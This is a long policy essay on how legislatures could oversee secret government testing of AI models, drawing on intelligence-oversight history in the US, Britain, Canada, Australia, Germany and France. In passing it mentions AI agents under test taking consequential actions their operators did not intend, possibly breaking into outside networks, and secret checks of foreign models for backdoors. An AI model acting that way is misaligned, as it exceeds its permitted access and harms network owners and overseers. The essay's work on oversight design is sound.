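The Senate Intelligence Committee learned far more from documents than it had from briefings. In March 2009, after news that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate. The CIA would not send its files to the Senate, so committee staff read more than six million pages at a CIA site in Virginia, on CIA-supplied computers with a section of the network reserved for the committee. In 2010 staff noticed that documents they had been able to read were disappearing; the CIA had removed about 920 of them.

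The staff also found an internal CIA review that, according to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, supported some of their criticisms. They took a printout of part of it to a safe in the Senate. The CIA suspected that the staff had obtained the review improperly, and in January 2014 its director, John Brennan, told Feinstein that agency staff had searched the committee's computers. That March, Feinstein said publicly that the CIA might have violated the constitutional separation of powers. Brennan denied that the agency had hacked the Senate.

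In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologised. A CIA review board later recommended no punishment, partly because the two sides had never clearly agreed on rules for the shared network. The Justice Department brought no charges against CIA employees or Senate staff.

The full study runs to more than 6,700 pages. In December 2014 the committee published about 525 of them, or 8 per cent, after arguing with the executive over redactions for eight months. It chose to negotiate rather than try to publish over the president's objection. Republicans had withdrawn from the inquiry in 2009, and they and the CIA disputed its finding that harsh methods had produced no unique intelligence. They also objected that staff had not interviewed CIA officers. The committee blamed the lack of interviews on a parallel criminal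 investigation. The public can't settle much of this dispute from the published pages alone.

A committee that reads classified AI test results from CAISI or the NSA should settle the terms of access before a dispute arises. It should have its own computers, a fixed index of the files and a written rule on who may remove or search anything. Such an index would have shown at once that the 920 documents were missing.

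### Whether secret briefings silence legislators

Many critics think limited briefings do more to protect the executive than to inform Congress. In 2006 Representative Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that the eight members briefed could not take notes, consult a lawyer or talk to colleagues. Senator Jay Rockefeller had raised similar objections in 2003, after a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme. He wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that without staff or legal advice he could not evaluate the programme, "much less endorse" it, and kept a sealed copy of the letter as proof that he had objected. The programme continued, and the executive could still say that it had informed Congress.

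Defenders reply that leaders can take their worries directly to the president and use the budget to stop a programme. The restrictions may also be weaker than members believe. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* notes that the ban on telling committee colleagues seems to be more a convention than a binding rule. But a leader who broke the convention would risk blame for any later leak, and might get less information next time.

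Full committees have sometimes changed policy in secret. In 1982 the House and Senate placed a ban on using CIA money to overthrow Nicaragua's government in the classified annex to an intelligence act. Edward Boland, the chair of the House committee, then proposed it openly, and the House approved it by 411 votes to 0. Reagan administration officials later evaded a stricter version, but members had at least been able to legislate. The interrogation study helped produce another law, which in 2015 limited every agency to the interrogation methods in an Army manual. It came a little over 13 years after the first briefing and almost seven years after President Obama had ended the programme. A law that took that long would come too late for an AI model that is obsolete in a year.

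*Eyes on Spies* (2011), by the political scientist Amy Zegart, blames Congress itself for much of the weakness in intelligence oversight. It found that the intelligence committees lack expertise and have weak control over money. Voters seldom reward work on intelligence, and few interest groups press members to do it. Congress's own rules make the problem worse. The House generally limits members to eight years on its intelligence committee, so they leave at about the time they have learned the subject. The Senate dropped a similar limit in 2004. Separate appropriations committees decide the spending, so an agency that loses an argument with the intelligence committee can seek a better answer from them.

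Zegart's explanation seems to account for more of the record than secrecy alone does. The full Senate committee knew about the interrogation programme from September 2006 but did not start its study until March 2009. But the briefing rules caused Rockefeller's difficulty, and more experience would not have given him the lawyer he lacked. Both problems would be worse with AI, because few members can judge a test result without technical help. Letting each of the eight members bring one cleared technical adviser and keep notes in a government safe would add little risk of leaks. Longer service and real power over budgets would require the chambers to rearrange their committees, perhaps by creating a joint one, and the committees that would lose power have usually resisted such changes.

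## Secret oversight in other democracies and its limits

US law entitles some members of Congress to be told about most covert actions before they begin. Legislators in other democracies usually have no such right, and governments there have more say over what legislators may read and publish. The main comparisons are Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS), Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel (PKGr) and France's Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence (DPR).

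| Body | Who appoints members | What it can demand | Who can refuse | Who controls publication | Covers an AI safety agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISC (UK) | Each House, from the prime minister's nominees | Information from the bodies it oversees | A secretary of state | The prime minister, who can require cuts after consulting the committee | Not at present |
| NSICOP (Canada) | The cabinet, on the prime minister's recommendation | Departments' information on the subject of a review | The responsible minister, with reasons | The prime minister, who can require cuts | Yes, for work related to national security |
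| PJCIS (Australia) | Each chamber, from the government's nominees | Witnesses and documents, mainly on administration and spending | The responsible minister, by a certificate that no court can question | The committee, after ministers advise on what is too sensitive | No |
| PKGr (Germany) | The Bundestag, by a majority of all its members | Files, data, entry to premises and answers from staff | The federal government, with reasons | The panel, but a public comment on a particular case needs a two-thirds vote | No |
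| DPR (France) | Four committee chairs sit automatically; the presidents of the two chambers choose the other four | Certain documents, and hearings with ministers and heads of services | The government | The delegation, which must leave out everything classified | No |

Canada is the exception in the last column because its law lets NSICOP review any department's activity that relates to national security or intelligence. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in its industry department in 2024, would come within that remit whenever it tested a model for risks such as bioweapons. The Australian and German laws instead name particular agencies, none of which is an AI safety agency. France's national institute for AI evaluation works partly under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, but it isn't an intelligence service, so the DPR would have to argue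 that model testing is part of intelligence policy.

Canada's committee also has the least independence of the five. The cabinet can dismiss its members at any time. If a minister refuses it information, the law bars it from going to court, and it can only record its dissatisfaction in a report. In Germany, two-thirds of the panel's members can take a dispute with the government to the Federal Constitutional Court.

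In Britain, a secretary of state can withhold information from the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), but the head of an intelligence agency can't. The official notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013* explain the two grounds for doing so. The first covers sensitive information that the committee should not see for reasons of national security. The second covers anything a minister could properly withhold from an ordinary Commons select committee, even for reasons unrelated to national security. This second ground is an odd limit, because the ISC exists to see material that select committees can't.

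### Whether the ISC covers the AI Security Institute

The Intelligence and Security Committee lists the bodies it oversees on its website: MI5, MI6, GCHQ, Defence Intelligence, the National Cyber Force, the Homeland Security Group in the Home Office, and two Cabinet Office units, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat. The AI Security Institute is not among them, although some of its work is plainly sensitive. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had received Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Narayan confirmed in a ministerial answer to an MP that the institute works with the national security community (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

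The institute has also changed departments. In July the government announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office from the science department, which was being broken up (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). By September the Cabinet Office was announcing the institute's appointments, including its vice-chair (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute is now in the same department as two bodies that the ISC oversees, but the committee's remit does not extend to the rest of the department.

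An earlier case suggests that moving a unit within government makes little difference to who oversees it. The Investment Security Unit advises on the security risks of foreign takeovers. The government moved it into the National Security Secretariat, which the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) oversees, but left scrutiny of the unit to the Commons business committee. The ISC complained about this in its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), pointing out that select committees can't routinely handle classified information. They lack secure computers, secure storage and vetted staff. In July 2026 the government moved the unit again, to the business department.

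The ISC can follow part of the institute's work indirectly, through MI5 and GCHQ. In October 2026 MI5 opened a centre to assess threats from AI (Constantin 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). If the institute passes a test result to either agency, the committee can ask that agency what it did with the result. The committee has no equivalent right to ask the institute how the testers got the result or which results they did not share.

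Select committees can question the institute about its unclassified work, but one has had trouble even arranging a meeting. On 7 September the chair of the Commons business committee complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. According to *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the institute then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences.

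So no committee of Parliament can routinely examine the institute's secret tests. This could change without a new act, because the 2013 Act lets the ISC oversee other government work on intelligence or security if a memorandum of understanding between the committee and the prime minister includes it. In *Intelligence and Security Committee*, a minister's answer from April, Jarvis (2026) says the Cabinet Office is reviewing the memorandum and that both sides would have to agree to any change. The committee argues that its remit already extends to all such work across government, and that the bodies named in the memorandum are only examples.

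A letter from ministers may be an even quicker route. According to the committee, the Foreign and Defence Secretaries added the National Cyber Force to its remit by letter, and the memorandum hasn't changed since 2013. Malik and colleagues instead state that ministers revised the memorandum in 2020 to add the force. A similar letter could add the AI Security Institute, although the precedent is imperfect because the force drew heavily on GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, whose intelligence work the committee already covered.

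### Staff, independence and delay

Adding the institute to the list would achieve little if nobody had time to examine it. When Parliament widened the ISC's remit in 2013, ministers and the committee agreed on 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million. By 2024/25 the Cabinet Office had reduced these to nine posts and £1.425 million, and the following year it cut the budget again, to £1.363 million. Over the same period the bodies the committee oversees grew quickly:

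| Body | Staff in 2013 | Staff in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| ISC's own office | 15.1 posts | 9 posts |
| Joint Intelligence Organisation | Just over 50 | 116 |
| National Security Secretariat | Just over 100 | More than 233 |
| Homeland Security Group | Just over 500 | 1,229 |

The committee told Parliament that at times it had been unable to perform its legal functions. It also wanted to hire specialists in new technology but couldn't do so within its nine posts, an important limitation if it is ever to read AI test results.

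The ISC's staff work for the committee, but the Cabinet Office employs them. This became a conflict of interest in 2013, when the committee began to oversee parts of the Cabinet Office. Both sides agreed that the staff should leave, but a plan to move them to Parliament fell through, and the government promised safeguards in the meantime. The committee's annual report complains that officials have "completely ignored" those promises in recent years and put its staff under exceptional pressure. In March 2024 its members voted unanimously for an independent office, which would probably require an amendment to the 2013 Act. The AI Security Institute's move makes this more urgent, because if the committee gained oversight of the institute, the Cabinet Office would be responsible for the institute and also employ the people checking it.

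Some of this has improved. In December 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) announced that it had permission for more staff and was recruiting, and Jarvis confirmed in an April 2026 answer that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the larger budget. The committee's annual meetings with the prime minister lapsed after December 2014, and Keir Starmer offered to revive them ten years later.

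The prime minister's control over publication can also delay reports. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* requires the committee to leave out anything that the prime minister, after consulting it, considers harmful to the agencies' work. The Intelligence and Security Committee notes that the Act sets no deadline for this decision, and the committee relies on a convention that the prime minister will answer within ten days. It finished its report on Iran in November 2023. The agencies were still checking the report when the general election intervened, and there was no committee for more than six months in 2024. On 27 March 2025 the committee sent the report to the prime minister and asked for a reply by 6 April (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). The report was published in July, about 20 months after the committee finished it.

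A government that controls when an oversight report is published can delay it for political reasons. In 2019 the UK government held back the Intelligence and Security Committee's report on Russian influence until after that year's election. According to the Institute for Government, it apparently did so because of the report's conclusions and not to protect secrets.

Some of the committee's reports are never published. In May 2021 it began an inquiry into the agencies' use of cloud computing. More than four and a half years later, in January 2026, the prime minister received a closed report, to which he sent a closed reply in March. *Intelligence and Security Committee* (Starmer, 2026), a written statement of three sentences, disclosed this exchange, but the public learned nothing of the inquiry's findings.

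In 2023 the judge who led the inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing suggested that the Intelligence and Security Committee monitor the inquiry's secret recommendations. The committee declined, explaining in its *Statements* that the restrictions on its reporting mean it "cannot be transparent about its work".

In 2026 a dispute arose in Britain over who should have the final say on sensitive government papers. On 4 February the House of Commons ordered the government to release papers on Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington, and to refer any that might harm national security or international relations to the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC). The ISC (2026) told officials that Parliament had meant it to be the "final arbiter" on those papers, while officials discussed whether the decision belonged to the government. In November, with more papers still to come, Little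 (2026), the Cabinet Office's top official, wrote to the committee's chair about referring any sensitive ones.

Andrew Tyrie, a former MP, sees the episode as a reason for reform. *Watching the watchers* (Tyrie, 2026) proposes changes to the committee's remit, funding, access to information and control over its own reports, preferably by law. According to a summary by the APPG on Extraordinary Rendition, a parliamentary group that Tyrie founded, he argues that a committee trusted to rule on the Mandelson files should have stronger powers in its ordinary work.

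### Operations under way

Even a well-staffed committee may have no right to examine an operation until it is over. The reason for this ongoing-operations exclusion is that a leak could get an officer killed or warn the target, and legislators might try to direct the operation themselves. The exclusion takes three main forms.

Australia's Intelligence Services Act 2001 bars the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS) outright from reviewing particular operations that the agencies "have been, are being or are proposed to be" undertaking. The bar covers even operations that ended years ago. Neither a minister nor the committee can lift it under this provision, so Parliament would have to change the law or another body would have to review the operation.

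In Britain the prime minister helps to decide. The 2013 Act gives the ISC three routes to a particular operational matter:

- the committee and the prime minister both accept that it is not part of an ongoing operation and is of significant national interest;
- the prime minister asks the committee to consider it;
- an agency or department volunteers information, and the committee considers only that.

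The duty to supply what the committee asks for under the *Justice and Security Act 2013* applies only to the first two routes. On the third, the agencies choose what to send. In July 2025 a former defence secretary suggested on the radio that the ISC couldn't look at current operations at all. The committee replied that it can do so with ministers' agreement and has done so many times, though it may have no right to require the information.

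In Canada, by contrast, NSICOP may review an ongoing operation unless the responsible minister decides that this would injure national security. The minister must then give the committee reasons and tell it that the review can go ahead once the operation has ended or the danger has passed. A minister can still abuse this rule, for example by describing a permanent programme as one long operation. But the committee at least learns that there is something to ask about, and has a written reason to compare with later events.

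France's law most resembles Australia's, though it does not expressly exclude finished operations. It bars the DPR from receiving information about current operations, the government's instructions for them, or operational methods. German law has no general bar on sharing information about current operations, but the government may withhold material within the "core area" of executive responsibility. Germany's oversight panel covers the foreign and domestic intelligence services and military counter-intelligence, so a cyberattack by the armed forces would probably be outside its remit.

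### Six bodies scored

Malik and colleagues, writing in October 2026, asked which legislatures could be told about an autonomous cyber weapon before or just after its release. They compared six oversight bodies: the American intelligence committees, India's parliamentary defence committee, and the British, German, French and Australian bodies described above. They scored each on five dimensions: legal access to classified material, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, ability to publish a finding, and a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations.

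Five of the six have closed sessions and legal access to secrets, and only India's committee has neither. Several of the laws that let a committee read secrets also keep particular operations from it, so Malik and colleagues dropped their initial view that these powers ranked the six by readiness. They think governments opened their files on condition that legislators would not second-guess operations in progress. They conclude that, of the six, at most the American committees could lawfully receive notice of a particular operation today, and only if it is run as covert action.

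This finding is useful, but it conflates whether a body may receive a notice with whether it is entitled to one. Malik and colleagues discuss only the first British route, and the other two would let the ISC receive a notice if the prime minister or an agency chose to send it. They discuss Canadian law but leave Canada out of the scored table, although NSICOP could receive a notice unless a minister objected. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that, among these countries, only American law clearly obliges the executive to report particular secret operations in advance, and only some of them.

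The researchers tested their scoring by giving the laws' names and the definitions to three separate runs of a language model, none of which could see the paper or the other runs. Each run scored the six bodies on the five dimensions and on a sixth question, whether the body may lawfully receive material on a particular ongoing or proposed operation. The runs agreed on 30 of the 36 scores. Overall agreement was 0.82 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but it was only 0.24 on the power to compel evidence. The runs matched the researchers' scores exactly 53 per cent of the time and came within one step 94 per cent of the time. Where they differed, the researchers had usually given the higher score.

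The low figure for compulsion is a warning. Malik and colleagues score Germany's panel as having no power to compel, but the German act lets it demand files, enter the services' premises and question their staff, who must answer fully and truthfully.

The high overall figure offers limited reassurance because three runs of one model can easily share a misreading. All three answered "no" for Britain on the sixth question, as the researchers had, although the voluntary route is in the same subsection as the bar. No independent human coders checked the table, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the model is no substitute for them. Two lawyers from each country, working separately, would provide a much better test, and it would not take long with six bodies.

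They also examined three past cyber operations and found no legislative review in any of them. Only Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iranian nuclear centrifuges that came to light in 2010, involved democracies. The other two were Russian and Chinese, so they are weak evidence of how a committee like the ISC would behave.

### A notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify an oversight body within 72 hours of authorising any offensive autonomous system that can start a cyber operation without a person approving each attack and that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that the government had established internally who deployed and commanded the system, and that someone had assessed whether the harm was proportionate. It would also give the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects, but the underlying evidence would stay with the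 government. As in Canada, a minister could postpone the committee's full review while the operation ran, but would have to give reasons and lift the delay when it ended.

A written confirmation is easy to produce even if nobody did the work. The committee could therefore hold a closed session to ask the technical staff who reviewed the system which documents they read, what they considered and who approved the result. Malik and colleagues argue that several people will find it much harder to keep up a false story under follow-up questions than to sign a false form. They concede that nobody has directly tested this in secret oversight. German law already comes close to providing the power needed for such questioning.

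The notice can arrive after the operation has ended. If a minister authorises an operation on Monday morning and it finishes on Wednesday, the notice isn't due until Thursday. The duty creates a useful record and a date for questions, but it wouldn't give legislators a chance to object to a quick attack.

Malik and colleagues themselves raise a more damaging objection. The duty, as they first describe it, depends on the government's own finding about who commanded the deployment, so a government that preferred to tell nobody could avoid it by never making the finding. They respond by attaching the duty to the authorisation, which somebody has to give before the system can run.

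That closes the easiest loophole but leaves at least two others. The proposal exempts defensive tools, and officials could call an agent defensive even if it wiped the servers an attack came from. They could also sign one broad authorisation for a year of operations and send only one notice. Legislators could address the first loophole by requiring a quarterly list of every autonomous deployment, including those the government considers exempt, with its reasons. They could address the second by making each authorisation lapse after 90 days, so a long campaign would require a new notice every quarter. Both remedies still rely on officials to keep an honest list, and a committee with nine staff would struggle to check it.

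### From cyber weapons to model tests

The lesson about triggers applies, with little change, to an AI safety agency's secret tests. If the law required notice only when the agency concluded that a model was dangerous, the agency could avoid giving notice by keeping a worrying result under review indefinitely. The duty to notify should start when the agency finishes a test, whatever it found. The agency could send one page within 72 hours naming the model, the dates, the risk it examined and everyone who had received the results. Analysis often takes weeks, so the findings could follow.

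Legislators can also question AI testers in closed session, which may work better for tests than for weapons. A tester can say how many attempts the model had, whether its safeguards were switched off and who asked for changes to the draft. Legislators can ask a second tester the same questions separately and use the logs to settle most disagreements.

The case for excluding live operations from oversight is much weaker for an AI safety agency. A test on the agency's own computers puts no officer in danger, and the agency can usually run it again if something interrupts it. The developer normally knows about the test already. There are exceptions, such as a secret examination of a foreign model for backdoors, where a leak would reveal the testers' findings to the other government. A delay with stated reasons, as in Canada, would be enough in those cases.

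Much of the rest of the proposal has no counterpart in testing. A test has no target to describe or commander to identify, and it does not normally require a judgement about proportionate harm. The danger of disclosure also lasts longer for some test results. It may mostly pass when a cyber operation ends, but a model's instructions for making a pathogen will still be dangerous years later. The committee can learn at once that a test took place and what its general result was, but the instructions themselves may never need to leave the laboratory.

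Any law that puts an AI safety agency under a secret committee's oversight should also state that testing a model is not an operation. Otherwise, a British government could describe a standing test programme as an ongoing security operation, and an Australian or French government might treat the design of a test as an operational method.

A test can accidentally turn into something like an operation. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September about several incidents that summer in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators did not intend. The AI Security Institute had itself reported such a case. If an agent under test gets into an outsider's network, the committee needs to know about possible damage, the owner's response and whether the agent is still active, much as it would after a cyberattack. Nobody will have authorised the intrusion,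 so the 72 hours would have to run from when the agency discovers it.

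## One specialised committee or several

A law that requires notice of a dangerous test result has to name the committee that will receive the notice. Congress has no obvious candidate, because it has never made a single committee responsible for AI. Members proposed several ways to change this in late 2026. The most ambitious proposal is modelled on a committee that oversaw nuclear energy from 1946 to 1977.

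### How Congress divides AI

In the House, the Speaker refers each new bill to every committee whose subjects it covers. One committee leads, and the others consider only the parts within their subjects. According to the U.S. House of Representatives record, the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in July 2026 and also to the Science Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), H.R. 8516, had gone to seven committees in April: Science in the lead, then Energy and Commerce, Agriculture, Oversight, Education and Workforce, Judiciary, and Ways and Means. It went to so many because it combines many smaller bills, including ones on farm research, a tax credit for cybersecurity training and a right to sue over intimate deepfakes.

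H.R. 8516 would also write CAISI into law. If both bills passed, the Science Committee would probably lead oversight of CAISI, and Energy and Commerce that of the new Under Secretary for AI Security. But CAISI and the Under Secretary would both answer to the Commerce Secretary. Neither bill went to the Armed Services or Intelligence committees, which are the most likely to hear about secret AI work.

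House leaders have mostly tried to coordinate the committees instead of replacing them. In March the chairs of Energy and Commerce, Judiciary and Science joined the Speaker in promising to act on the Trump administration's AI framework (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). An earlier bipartisan task force on AI had 24 members from 20 committees, according to PYMNTS. The division of AI work among committees is confusing enough that a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, published a one-page guide to it for congressional aides (*The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, 2026).

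The most familiar complaint about divided oversight is that officials spend their time answering the same questions from different committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. The Commerce Department may face something similar in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that lawmakers have promised, and one entry, on the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department, names six members.

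Duplication would be more of a nuisance than a disaster for CAISI. Suppose six committees each want a quarterly briefing, and each briefing takes three people a week to prepare. That comes to 72 person-weeks a year, or about 5 per cent of the time of 29 staff, roughly the number the centre's $10 million budget would pay for.

It is worse when no committee feels responsible. No committee is known to have insisted on an explanation for the halt to CAISI's publications, and each chair could reasonably think the matter belonged to another committee.

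Dividing oversight among several committees has some advantages. If an agency refuses to give a member information, the member can try another committee with a different claim to it. A company that wants a weak law has to persuade several chairs. Several committees also hear from a wider range of witnesses. The Science Committee's usual witnesses know how to measure a model, while the Judiciary Committee's know more about what happens to people a model harms. Congress gave up most of these advantages when it put nuclear energy under one committee.

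### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a joint committee on atomic energy in September 1945, a month after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Senate approved it without debate, but President Truman's allies in the House preferred the existing committees and did not pass it. For much of the next year, Congress argued about whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. A bill by Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator, settled the argument in favour of civilians. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the nuclear programme and a joint committee to oversee it. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946.

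The committee had nine members from each chamber, and no party could hold more than five of a chamber's nine seats. From 1953 the chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. Members faced no term limit and could keep their other committee seats, so few left. Leaders tended to choose senior members and by custom included some from the Armed Services and foreign affairs committees.

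The 1946 act required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* notes that the same wording was later applied to the House and Senate intelligence committees, which have benefited less from it. The atomic committee insisted on hearing about decisions while they were still pending, so it could influence them. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and required every other agency to supply whatever the committee requested on the subject.

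All bills on atomic energy went to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It sent identical reports to both chambers, and if the House and Senate passed different versions of a bill, its own members negotiated the compromise. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the yearly bills authorising the Atomic Energy Commission's work needed such negotiations. From 1951, Congress also required the commission to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait a set period before acting on them, beginning with exchanges of secret data with other countries. Congress could block a decision during that period, though it rarely had to do more than threaten to. A modern committee could not have this power, because the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in *Chadha*.

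The committee had about 20 staff at any one time, when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. The staff worked in loose groups for military, civilian and legal matters. The committee set their pay, and members of each party had a say in hiring them. The committee could also borrow people from the agency it oversaw, which gave it more expertise but made it less independent of the agency.

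The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had far more access to secrets than the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the United States had, and the military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept them overseas. He joined the atomic committee in 1971 partly to find out.

Despite these powers, the committee was fairly passive in its first three years. In late 1949 it began pressing the commission to expand its programmes, and in the mid-1950s it fought the commission's chair, Lewis Strauss, who withheld information on the grounds that he was also advising the president. Strauss declined another term in 1958. The committee backed John McCone as his successor only after obtaining assurances that McCone shared its view of how to run the commission.

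### Powerful and too close to its subject

Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, thought it was probably the most powerful in the history of Congress. They believed that without it the country would have spent much less on atomic energy and the technology would have been considerably less advanced. Another study credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from the navy's hostility. These achievements are better evidence that the committee promoted atomic energy well than that it was good at finding faults in the programme.

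Green and Rosenthal also described the drawbacks. Congress usually received only one bill when it might have chosen between two, and the committee and the executive settled many important questions in private. Other members of Congress deferred to the committee because few of them knew much about the subject or could read the secret material. Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that nobody was quite sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission.

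The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's shared enthusiasm for nuclear power became a liability when the public began to worry about reactor safety. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate research agency. The same year the House gave another committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats took away the committee's power over legislation in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August.

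The Congressional Research Service doubts that Congress could recreate the committee's influence just by copying its powers, since much of that influence came from forceful members and an executive branch that yielded to it. The government owned most of the nuclear programme in 1946, so the committee's right to see the commission's files gave it access to nearly all the important facts. The same right would give Congress less information about AI, because private companies build frontier models and CAISI's files are far less complete.

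An older objection concerns the separation of powers. When Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a joint intelligence committee on the atomic model in the 1950s, the CIA memo *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* argued that Congress may investigate and legislate but that the executive controls departments. The CIA had an obvious interest in making this argument, although Hosmer's complaint suggests it had some merit. The Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal in 1956. The 9/11 Commission revived the idea in 2004, and Congress again declined to adopt it.

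### The proposals for 2027

On 7 December 2026 Senator Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, called for a Joint Committee on AI "with full power to pass laws and conduct oversight", citing the nuclear precedent (Slotkin, 2026). Committees cannot pass laws, so she presumably meant the power to send bills to both chambers. Popli (2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*) reports that she also wants an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models and on building data centres. Republicans who might support the committee will be wary if it is tied to the pause.

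Others want something smaller. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, proposed a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In November, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) published a letter asking the two candidates for Senate majority leader to consider a similar committee, which would "complement" the existing ones. Part of the letter's argument is that the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. Party advantage is a poor basis for a committee whose Democratic and Republican members would have to review classified material together. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, favours a committee of both chambers and is concerned mainly with automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work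 of building their successors.

The legal form affects how likely each proposal is to succeed. The two chambers can create a joint committee by resolution, without the president's approval. But the atomic committee's right to information came from a statute. The president could veto a similar bill, while agencies could more easily ignore a duty that existed only in a resolution. The Senate can set up a select committee alone, but opponents could require 60 votes, and by Hickenlooper's count Democrats will have at most 56.

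Several existing or proposed AI commissions would not oversee CAISI. A bipartisan bill described in Ripon Advance's *New AI commission would be established under Obernolte's bill* would create a commission of experts and lawmakers on AI and the economy. House Democrats set up a party commission for 2026 whose tasks include writing the party's AI agenda, according to the Office of Rep. Gottheimer's *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence*.

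The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is closer to the subject. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, launched it on 19 November. Its co-chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. Smalley reports that the caucus plans to bring in developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers after AI incidents, and to help members who sit on none of the relevant committees. But it is a voluntary group that can't issue a subpoena, send a bill to the floor or demand a classified report, and House rules don't let a caucus hire its own staff. It could still prevent one problem the atomic committee had, that hardly anybody else in Congress understood the subject well enough to disagree.

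Some critics fear that any new body would work too much in private. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, made a consequential mistake in 2023 by conducting much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors. Their criticism concerns policymaking, which rarely needs secrecy. A committee could meet their objection and still hold closed sessions on a bioweapons test, provided it debated the resulting bill in public.

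### One secret test, three designs

Suppose that on 5 April 2027 CAISI and the NSA finish a classified evaluation of an American model and find that it can break into the control systems of power stations without human help. The developer plans to release the model on 15 April. Under current law, the NSA would have to tell the intelligence committees only if it judged the test a significant intelligence activity. Even if it made that judgment on 5 April, its deadline for telling them would be 19 April, four days after the release.

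If Congress required notice within 72 hours of the end of every test, the notice could go to a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, to a security-cleared subcommittee in each chamber with members from the existing committees, or to a technical staff that several committees share.

| | Joint committee | Cleared subcommittees | Shared technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
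| By 8 April: who is told | 18 members and their own staff | About a dozen members in each chamber | The staff, and the leaders of each committee they serve |
| 9 to 12 April: who checks the test | The committee's experts | Whichever cleared aides the parent committees can spare | One team, writing a single assessment for everyone |
| 13 April: who questions officials | One closed hearing | A closed hearing in each chamber | Any committee that chooses to |
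| If members want a new law | The same bill goes to both chambers | Members ask their parent committees for one | Committees may draft rival bills |

None of them could stop the release. They could press the Commerce Secretary to act, and they would know by 13 April whether the Secretary had a good reason not to.

The joint committee would be quickest, since officials would have one hearing to attend and one set of experts to satisfy. It would also be the easiest to reassure, because if the Secretary persuaded its members that the developer's safeguards were adequate, no other committee would have seen the test. An AI committee could also take on a mission, as the atomic committee did. That mission would most likely be to stay ahead of China, and members would then not welcome a finding that delayed an American model. The atomic committee's history doesn't show what would happen if different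 parties controlled the House and the Senate, because that never occurred while the committee existed.

A cleared subcommittee would spread the knowledge more widely. A member from the Science Committee could ask about the test, and one from Armed Services about the military's own power supply. The House had a similar panel from 2007 to 2011, when members of its Appropriations and Intelligence committees examined intelligence spending together. The panel could only make recommendations, and the appropriators still made the decisions. An AI subcommittee would have the same problem on 14 April, when its members would have to persuade their parent committees to act without telling them what the model could do.

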